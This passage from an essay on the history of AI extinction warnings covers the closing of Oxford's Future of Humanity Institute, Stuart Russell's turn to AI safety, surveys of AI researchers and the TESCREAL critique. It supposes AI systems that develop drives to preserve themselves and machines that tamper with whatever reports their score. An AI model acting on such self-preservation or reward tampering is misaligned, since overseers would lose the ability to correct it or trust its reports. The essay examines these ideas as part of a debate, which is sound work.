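FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and several of its staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after a new chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, apart from some negotiated exceptions. Much of the £13.3 million grant stayed unspent. In 2021 the institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university to escape the restrictions. That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter, which someone passed to the faculty, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

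By then the institute had moved into a building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was planning to donate large sums to the movement's causes, and some FHI staff travelled to the Bahamas to meet his team. His business collapsed in late 2022, and his fraud damaged the reputation of his allies.

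Then, on 9 January 2023, Sandberg posted a document on Twitter in which Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic, had found the email, and Bostrom published it himself when he heard it was about to come out. (Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is the key moral priority of our time.) Bostrom, then 23, had written in a discussion of offensive ways of speaking that black people were more stupid than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. In the same email, he denied disliking black people and used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear the sentence.

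In the apology Bostrom called the email disgusting and said that he completely repudiated it. He said he had also apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal access to education, food and health care for some differences in people's abilities, and wrote that he was not an expert on whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Some of his staff disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague called it "insensitive". Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism had its roots in eugenics.

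The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. He returned to work, but later that year the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Why Oxford closed it

Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. When he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, he was told it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. In its public statement, Oxford said only that it regularly considers how best to organise research and decided to close FHI after doing so.

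The staff mostly blamed the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, and recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Staff believed the faculty intended the freezes to stifle their work, and one wondered whether other academics were jealous of an institute that had grown larger than the faculty it belonged to.

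Other former staff thought FHI had brought much of this on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped run it, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a shorter account for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ough gives the example of a SIM card the institute bought for a visitor and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the bills. Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics.

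Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, gave an explanation without blaming either side. Philosophers at Oxford valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. In its early years, when it had little money, the institute had to satisfy the philosophers. Once Open Philanthropy was funding it, the institute could stop trying to please them, though it still needed the faculty to process its grants and approve its appointments.

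The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before anyone published it. It may still have made the university less willing to rescue an institute that was already shrinking. The link with effective altruism does not look like a sufficient cause either, because the Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to the same movement, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Ough considered the Global Priorities Institute's work more academically legible than FHI's.

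Almost all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. Timpson declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's questions by sending him its public statement. *Asterisk* discloses that it also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. At a pub gathering after FHI closed, the philosopher Toby Ord, one of its longest-serving researchers, told his colleagues that the closure had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

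Within four months Oxford announced a new laboratory in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely different staff, for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. The faculty was apparently still willing to house research on the future of AI, whatever it had disliked about FHI.

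## When AI researchers began to warn, 2014–2026

Stuart Russell was asking what success in AI would lead to twenty years before Bostrom's book appeared. The 1994 first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig had a section called "What if we do succeed?". He said in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that people in AI had not seemed to be thinking about the question much, probably because success was too far away. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, called "The Big Picture", left him with the impression that most people in the field did not want to discuss the long-term effects of major advances, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

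Russell held a chair at Berkeley and had written more than 200 papers, so nobody could call him an amateur. His case for caution also had nothing to do with living forever or becoming posthuman. If the outsiders had struggled mainly because of their credentials and associations, Russell should have had a much easier time.

### Why Russell spoke up

By early 2014 Russell thought the reasons for waiting were weaker than five or ten years before. Many parts of AI had improved quickly, and he expected a race because a small improvement to an algorithm could earn a company billions of dollars. A year later he described an example of the progress to Quanta Magazine, a neural network that had learned within hours to play Atari video games better than people, starting with only the picture on the screen and the aim of raising the score. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed,"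 he said.

He also credited the arguments, which he said had become more refined over the previous few years. He was most convinced by the argument that a machine may be extremely good at pursuing a goal that is not quite right, which he illustrated with Bostrom's paperclips. So the outsiders' arguments and the behaviour of new systems both influenced him, but since he had raised the question in 1994, the new systems probably explain the timing better. Selman explained the change among his colleagues the same way.

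Russell gave GiveWell several reasons for his colleagues' lack of interest. For years the subject had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that GiveWell's notes described as "usually lacking strong technical credentials". Researchers sometimes saw the warnings as a technophobic attack on their field, and most of them had more immediate problems to work on. But he thought the key obstacle to research was the lack of a technical framework. A speaker with better credentials could make the subject more respectable, but would still need to show other researchers what to work on.

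### An article about a film

In 2014 Russell wrote a newspaper article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* began with a science fiction film and argued that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. The four men wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly reply "call us when you get here". Yet that, they argued, was more or less how people were treating AI.

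The article acknowledged that most of its argument came from the outsiders. It credited Good with realising that machines could repeatedly improve their own design, and Vinge with the word "singularity". It named four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the problem, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said there was little elsewhere.

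Russell was the only one of the four who did AI research, but the headline named only Hawking. The newspaper evidently thought a famous physicist would attract more readers than the co-author of the standard AI textbook. Naming Hawking made the article easier to notice but also easier to dismiss, because critics could answer that he did not work on AI.

### Learning what people want

Russell turned the warning into problems that AI researchers could recognise. He described one of them, inverse reinforcement learning, to Quanta Magazine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and works out which behaviour will earn the most, as the Atari program did. In the inverse version, the program watches someone behave and works out what reward that person seems to be pursuing. A household robot might see its owner crawl out of bed, grind brown beans in a noisy machine, add hot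 water and become happy. It should conclude that people value coffee in the morning.

With this method, nobody has to write down human values, but behaviour can be misleading. In Yudkowsky's example, a man reaches for poison that he has mistaken for water, and a machine watching him might conclude that he likes poison. Russell accepted that some human values might always remain mysterious, but thought it should be possible to show that a machine with the basics right could do little harm. He would still have to say which values are basic, because the paperclip argument is about goals that are only slightly wrong.

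He also wanted mathematical proofs that a machine would keep its original goal. He thought this would be relatively easy for the Atari program, because it can act only within the game. It is harder for a machine that can act in the real world, because the machine might tamper with whatever reports its score, and harder still for a program that can rewrite itself. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If a machine could turn itself into any other program, nobody could prove in advance that all its possible successors would be safe.

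This gave AI researchers who accepted the warning something to do, which they had lacked in 2009, though it didn't make the warning more likely to be true. Russell proposed that the field change its aim from building intelligence to building intelligence that is "provably aligned" with human values. He thought regulating basic research would be misguided, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre he advised.

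### Puerto Rico

In his conversation with GiveWell, Russell suggested that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two to work out a framework. He also recommended four other people to consult: Horvitz, Selman, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and Bostrom. All four were involved in a larger, shorter meeting the following January. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names nearly 80 people in the group photograph. The institute, which began in 2014, kept journalists out and barred anyone from repeating a speaker's remarks without permission.

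Nine of the eleven people on the scientific committee worked in AI, including Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind. But CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, reported that the money came from Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier taken up the Singularity Institute's cause. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Hanson were on the programme, and Anders Sandberg attended.

On the Sunday morning of the conference, AI researchers such as Demis Hassabis and Tom Mitchell discussed how and when someone might build human-level AI. The organisers left questions about what would happen next, including whether the machines would have goals, for an afternoon session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Although AI researchers had largely organised the conference, they made up only three of the eight speakers and panelists listed for this session, which addressed the warning itself. The three were Selman,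 Shanahan and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and the other five were Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

Russell drafted an open letter that came out that month, and was the first to sign it. It asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Thousands of people signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Musk, the 37th to sign, gave money for research, and by the end of March about 300 groups had applied for a share of it. In the institute's year-end newsletter, *2015*, Conn (2015) cited a Washington Post article that called 2015 the year the movement for beneficial AI went mainstream.

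The signatures show that by 2015 AI researchers could publicly support safety research without embarrassment. They are much weaker evidence of what the signatories thought about superintelligence. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense but wanted safer self-driving cars could sign the same letter. Its mild wording helps explain why so many people signed.

### Overpopulation on Mars

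Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, had built AI systems at Google and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Siegel (2015) reposted in February, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overcrowding might become a pressing problem if people colonised Mars, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so he inferred that human learning must work very differently.

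Ng claimed both that the danger is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Russell described work on it to Quanta Magazine within weeks, which counts against the second claim. Ng also said that he saw no path for the software he and his colleagues wrote to "turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentience. The warning depends on neither malice nor sentience. Ng could judge the programs of 2015 from experience, but he had no such experience of the machines the warning is about.

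The interview presented Ng as "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence" and set him against Musk and Hawking, who were not familiar with the technology. The journalist did mention that Hassabis, who also built AI systems, had made Google agree to an AI ethics board before it bought his company. Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again a year later. By then, he thought the hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash a more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

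Other critics relied more directly on credentials. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a blog post from May, began by observing that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) advised anyone who came across a frightening article about AI to ask first whether the author knew the technology, and possibly whether the author had hands-on experience of it. If not, he thought, the author might be no better a prophet than Jules Verne.

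Asking whether someone has experience in AI is a sensible first response to Hawking, and it would have been a sensible one to Vinge. But Russell, who gave the warning, has that experience as clearly as Ng, who dismissed it. Once there were experienced people on both sides, a reader could no longer settle the matter by asking who had experience.

### Moonshine

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a long interview with Jaron Lanier (2014), and invited other scientists to respond. Lanier repeated his view that the talk of AI taking over was religious, but he also gave a practical objection to it. Translation programs depend on examples that companies collect every day from millions of human translators, whom they don't pay for them. If people regard the program as an independent intelligent being, they overlook the translators. Lanier knew the industry, having been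 chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognising faces. He may well be right about the translators, but a program built from other people's work could still be hard to control.

MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggested that some of those who responded to Lanier had not had time to read Bostrom's book. Russell's response, which a commenter copied to LessWrong, began with an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, called the hope of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

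The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens, because few people remember the times an expert rightly dismissed an idea. Szilard was also a physicist, so this was one insider correcting another. Russell admitted that the story proved nothing about AI. He asked only for a convincing argument that the danger was more than infinitesimal, and he thought Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments met that standard because critics had left them largely unchallenged.

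### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni tried to find out what experts thought by asking them. In March 2016 AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom the society honours for sustained contributions to the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review (2016). Eighty fellows replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists their answers:

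| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni had asked experts when they expected superintelligent AI, not whether it threatened humanity, but the headline on his article was that they did not think it was a threat. Russell revealed that he was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years" in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply he wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. They also complained that Etzioni had attacked Bostrom's survey data and ignored Bostrom's argument about the danger.

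Three-quarters of those who replied to Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, though more than half of the fellows did not answer. The result is striking because many in the profession had associated the idea with futurists. The poll is good evidence against any claim made in 2016 that most experts expected superintelligence soon, but it provides very little evidence about whether they thought people could control it.

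### Hinton and the statement of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton had higher standing as an AI researcher than anyone who had given the warning before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that he was the most cited researcher in computer science at the time, and that his teams at the University of Toronto had made discoveries behind the AI boom of the 2010s. In May 2023 he left Google, where he had worked for ten years, because of his fears about AI. Later that month he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

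The statement was one sentence long and gave no reasons, which made it easier for people with different reasons to sign. We therefore can't tell from the names how many had accepted the outsiders' arguments and how many were reacting to the latest programs. In 2024, Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, were among the writers of an article in *Science* called "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The title's emphasis on progress is a small clue to their reasons. Another of the writers was Marcus Hutter, whose theoretical machine AIXI the Singularity Institute had criticized years before.

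Hinton thought that optimistic and pessimistic experts ultimately differed in temperament, not technical opinion, and said that he worried partly because he was "mildly depressed". If he is right, his knowledge of neural networks gives him less authority on the future than people assumed when he resigned, though arguments on either side could still be sound.

Governments reacted faster to this statement than they had to any earlier warning. Less than two weeks after it appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed measures towards governing AI worldwide. He said the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and that people must take these warnings seriously. Bostrom had briefed a UN committee on the same danger in 2015. Guterres's words are the most direct evidence that it mattered who gave the warning, because he gave the speakers' occupation as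 his reason for listening.

The comparison with 2015 is imperfect, though, because millions of people had used ChatGPT by the time Guterres spoke. He and his audience could see for themselves what AI programs could do. Fisher and Severini add that he made the experts sound more united than they were. Many disagreed about whether human-level AI would be dangerous, and some doubted that it would transform society at all.

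### Warning about one's own product

Company executives also gave warnings, which raised a new suspicion that the warnings were self-interested. The investor Marc Andreessen divided the pessimists into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists", by which he meant chief executives who wanted regulation to protect their companies from start-ups and free software. The executives were also accused of advertising, which is an understandable charge because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful.

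Andreessen's charge does not fit everyone who warned. Hinton gave up his job, and Russell worked at a university. Andreessen also invests in AI companies, so he stood to lose from the rules he was criticising. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, answered the charge that the warnings were advertising in testimony to the US Congress. She said that people in policy discussions often treated human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the big companies pursued it as an entirely serious goal.

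An executive can believe in the danger and profit from talking about it, so his motives are a poor guide to whether he is right. Asking what he will give up is more useful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI systems across the industry, the process Good had described in 1965. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whether or not its rivals did. That requires some sacrifice from a company, but far less than stopping would. An agreement among the leading companies about pace could also protect them from newer competitors, as Andreessen had feared.

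Employees had also published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Hinton, Bengio and others issued a paper in September. Few warnings about a technology have had the support of so many of its builders. These insiders could get a president's attention more easily than Good or Vinge could, but they could not make President Donald Trump agree. Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. At the end of the month, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which no court can enforce.

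### Experts in the wrong subject

Some supporters of the warning questioned their critics' credentials in turn. Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts" because building AI is a different skill from making it safe, just as someone may know everything about cement without knowing where a building needs emergency exits. The paper also lists some of the insults that people who warned about AI had received, including "luddite", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies".

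The comparison is fair up to a point, but he also wanted readers to discount people with no training in the subject, such as psychologists and web developers. If outsiders know too little and AI researchers know the wrong things, hardly anyone is left to disagree with AI safety researchers, whose own careers depend on there being a danger.

Yampolskiy thought AI researchers had a conflict of interest too, and compared them to tobacco companies. He reported that some senior researchers had got in touch about a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about its effect on research funding. This is more direct evidence of self-protection than anything from the 2009 panel, although he does not name the researchers and is a committed advocate.

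### What AI researchers had heard of

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether unworried AI experts had not encountered the arguments for existential risk. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

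Two of the safety ideas came from the outsiders. One was "instrumental convergence", Omohundro's point about self-protection and resources. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard it. The other was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which 8 per cent knew well or fairly well and 77 per cent had at most heard of. Many of the people best qualified to criticise these ideas had therefore never examined them. However, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives to preserve themselves, so some had reached Omohundro's conclusion without knowing his term.

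Experts familiar with the ideas were more worried. Of those who knew of "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

His figures support only a weak link. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was –0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. A good part of the correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than the others. Most of them came from the same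 fellowship programme that supported Field's study. Nine people in ten did not answer the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The survey also gave the critics some support, because the safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, especially the harder topics. Field relates this to a distinction made by Jacob Steinhardt, who as a graduate student had taken part in GiveWell's talk with Russell. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and expect some of them to get worse, while philosophers start from very advanced systems and are willing to reason about them without knowing the details. Each group can therefore think the other is ignorant of what matters most.

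The two groups still had something in common. Although 43 per cent of the experts thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks from AI, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. In 2009 the AAAI panel had proposed to reassure the public.

### Russell, Joy and a magazine article

Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, chosen at random, and then asked about the nine statements again. The readings were Russell's piece on Rutherford and Szilard, an excerpt from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, a vivid account of the near future by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* article that did not mention human-level AI or extinction.

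The participants rated Russell's piece most favourably, but Field found no significant difference in how the four readings changed people's opinions. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so he could have missed a small or moderate effect. The readings also differed in much more than their authors. Joy wrote largely about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, so a reader he failed to persuade may have been responding to the subject. Testing whether the messenger matters would require giving everyone the same text and changing only the author's name and occupation.

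Interviews hint that AI researchers do care who is giving the warning. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 of them in 2022 and, according to Field, found that they preferred material that was written by other machine learning researchers and was technical rather than philosophical. These two preferences are hard to separate, because machine learning researchers are also the people most likely to write technical material.

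The public may depend even more on who gives the warning. Fisher and Severini cite research showing that people without technical training understand AI poorly and rely on signals from prominent figures. But people can trust experts to describe a danger without trusting them to deal with it. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, and they preferred oversight like that for medicines to industry self-regulation. The institute campaigns for regulation, so a poll from a neutral organisation would be better evidence.

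Fisher and Severini also question how much technical expertise can settle. They argue that experts who disagree about the future of AI often disagree about history, such as whether technical progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Knowing how to train a neural network does not answer that question. One of Field's participants objected to a reading on these grounds, saying its forecasts resembled those Kurzweil used to make by extending the trend in computer chips.

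## Do transhumanist origins count against the warning?

By 2023 some of the most respected AI researchers were warning about superintelligence, but critics could still trace many of the researchers' arguments to people who had met on the Extropians' email list. Robert Geraci, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, and Adam Becker have argued that this history matters. Their case is that an ideology explains why people believe the warning, that its advocates' values distort which harms they notice, and that the warning serves the companies building AI.

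### A heaven made of machines

Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books about robots repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The believers those texts describe feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect God to replace it with a perfect one, where they will live for ever in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil, two of his main examples, expect machines to transform the world and people to escape death by moving their minds into machines, with evolution or technical progress taking the role of God.

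Kurzweil's views are easy to compare to religion. According to Fisher and Severini, he believes that order has grown exponentially since the first chemical structures formed after the Big Bang, that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, and that intelligence will eventually saturate the universe. He answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

Geraci's account fits the hope for superintelligence better than the warning about it. Ancient apocalyptic writers assured the faithful that good would win, and Kurzweil is nearly as confident of a good outcome. Wiener and Bostrom thought the outcome depended on whether designers gave the machine the right purpose, which is closer to an engineer's concern about a design.

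In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Gebru and Torres, the former longtermist who found Bostrom's 1996 email, extended the charge to a whole movement. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity to help bring about a utopia, cosmists want people to merge with technology and spread through space, and the Rationalists are the community around LessWrong.

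The paper mainly tries to explain why companies want to build AGI. It traces that goal through transhumanism to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which it divides into two waves, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Torres had already presented the case to general readers in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. There, Torres notes that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and describes transhumanism as a secular religion for atheists who missed the comforts of traditional religion, with a friendly AGI as its God and a hostile one as its demon.

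Torres treats the warning as a late addition to this religion, made when AGI came closer and some believers began to fear that the plan would backfire. The dates fit this account badly. Good wrote in 1959 about the extermination of the human race, before there was an organised movement whose plan could backfire. Torres also credits longtermists with pioneering AI safety but dates longtermism to the early 2010s, about a decade after Yudkowsky began writing about Friendly AI.

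In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Becker (2025) applies a similar criticism to today's technology billionaires. According to Kirkus Reviews, he calls their outlook "the ideology of technological salvation" and traces it to science fiction. Farrell (2025) reports that the book begins with Yudkowsky, who expects a "glorious transhumanist future" if people get AI right and extinction if they get it wrong. Becker can therefore treat the hope and the warning as parts of one belief, much as heaven and hell are parts of one religion. His criticism thus also covers the pessimists, whom Geraci's account fits less well.

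Reviewers found Becker's *More Everything Forever* persuasive on the whole, though one quoted by Book Marks thought most technologists were less blinkered than Becker sometimes suggests.

### Which disasters count

The critics' clearest evidence about values is Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide can't be an existential risk under this definition, because the rest of humanity survives it. Bostrom wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that other people fear climate change will bring.

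In 2013 Bostrom complained that a database of scholarly papers listed 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The chapter reports a similar search from March 2020, which found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide. Scholars had already been studying mass death, but as genocide, which Bostrom's definition excluded.

Torres thinks longtermism makes the distortion worse. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, and the 1.3 billion people now in poverty hardly count in a longtermist calculation that includes them. Torres also cites Yudkowsky, who endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay AGI, even at the risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, because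 humanity might then still reach the stars.

### Who benefits

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page where Gebru's research institute presents the 2024 paper, says that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. If people think the main danger is a godlike machine in the future, they may pay less attention to what companies are doing with existing machines. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, since another company will build it if the first one doesn't, and so gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

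The charge also has a historical version. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, describes the race to build AGI as a product of the movement itself. The evidence for this is fairly good. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found two organisations that study existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind, and the company found Peter Thiel partly through the Singularity Summit.

The charge doesn't require anyone to be lying. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, Ethan Zuckerman uses the word TESCREAL critically, but he thinks that the people who fear AI and the people who want to accelerate it are both sincere. The charge is more convincing as a claim about the warning's effects than about anyone's motives.

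### From open letters to legislation

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how extinction scenarios moved from open letters into government. In September 2023, four months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its warning about extinction to the European Parliament. A year later, Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the groups working on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

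According to a summary of *More Everything Forever*, Becker links effective altruism to two American policy research organisations, the RAND Corporation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and notes that Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 statement.

Bareis and colleagues cite critics who say that proposals like SB 1047 distract from the harm AI already does. But the bill would have required safety tests, created an oversight board and made large companies legally liable, so it is a poor example of a warning that helps companies avoid accountability.

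They mainly reviewed the academic literature, searching two databases and narrowing 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support, and a considerable proportion tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They ask whether regulators are facing plausible dangers or "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

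The review is good evidence that much of the academic writing is weak. It is weaker evidence about the warning itself, because it leaves out books and online essays, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky made much of their case. Bostrom's argument about goals doesn't depend on the machine being conscious. The review also lists Marc Andreessen among the people who brought the extinction agenda into American policy, although he rejects the warning.

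People can object to the warning's influence on policy without thinking it false. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They think extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both get in the way of governing AI.

### What the replies answer

Defenders of the warning often reply that where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments. This reply answers the claim about ideology if critics use it to argue that the warning is false. It does not answer the other two claims, since a true warning can still crowd out other concerns or help a company.

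Another reply is that many people who give the warning reject transhumanism or have no interest in it. Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that effective altruists often accept the arguments about AI without accepting transhumanism. The best example is Torres, who argued in The Washington Post that superintelligence could wipe people out, as Tangermann reports in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and the 2024 paper recommends that researchers work on well-defined tasks instead of AGI.

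This reply counts strongly against the claim about ideology, because someone who thinks transhumanism is dangerous has no transhumanist reason to believe the warning. It also weakens the claim about values. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction from AI is 5 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 400 million lives, not counting future people.

Critics of the acronym also object that it groups together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will kill people whom AI could have saved. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Shared assumptions of this kind explain why both men think superintelligence matters, but not why one of them fears it, so the critics' objection answers much of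 the claim about ideology. It also weakens the claim that the warning serves the builders, since Yudkowsky's ban would put them out of business.

Torres made the grouping harder to defend by defining it in two ways. Early in the 2023 essay, a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies, but later it is anyone "linked to" more than one, which includes far more people. James Hughes, a transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected to the acronym from the political left, in an article whose title mentions conspiracy theories. They criticized it again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). But the acronym describes some people well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom each fit several of its letters, and the communities have overlapped since the 1990s.

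Turing and Wiener gave the warning decades before the Extropians existed, which shows that people can reach it without the ideology. Turing wasn't serving AI companies either, since there were none in 1951. Critics can answer that the ideology has old roots too. Torres traces it to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, and Fisher and Severini point to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production and later predicted almost infinitely fast progress by 2025. But Wiener's warning about mistaken purposes didn't depend on any such law.

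Citing Turing and Wiener doesn't answer the claim about values. Brennan responds to it by arguing that the real dispute is about facts. People who think AI could cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Longtermism might even make climate change more important. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, which a longtermist could take as a reason to consider banning aeroplanes for a time.

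Brennan also defends Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war, arguing that governments have weighed that risk against other dangers since 1945 and that Torres's own moratorium would presumably have to be backed by the threat of force. That is fair on enforcement but doesn't address Yudkowsky's remark about survivors. Someone who cared mainly about people now alive probably wouldn't set the limit on acceptable deaths where he did. The critics are right that values affect what advocates are willing to sacrifice, even if they don't affect how likely the danger is.

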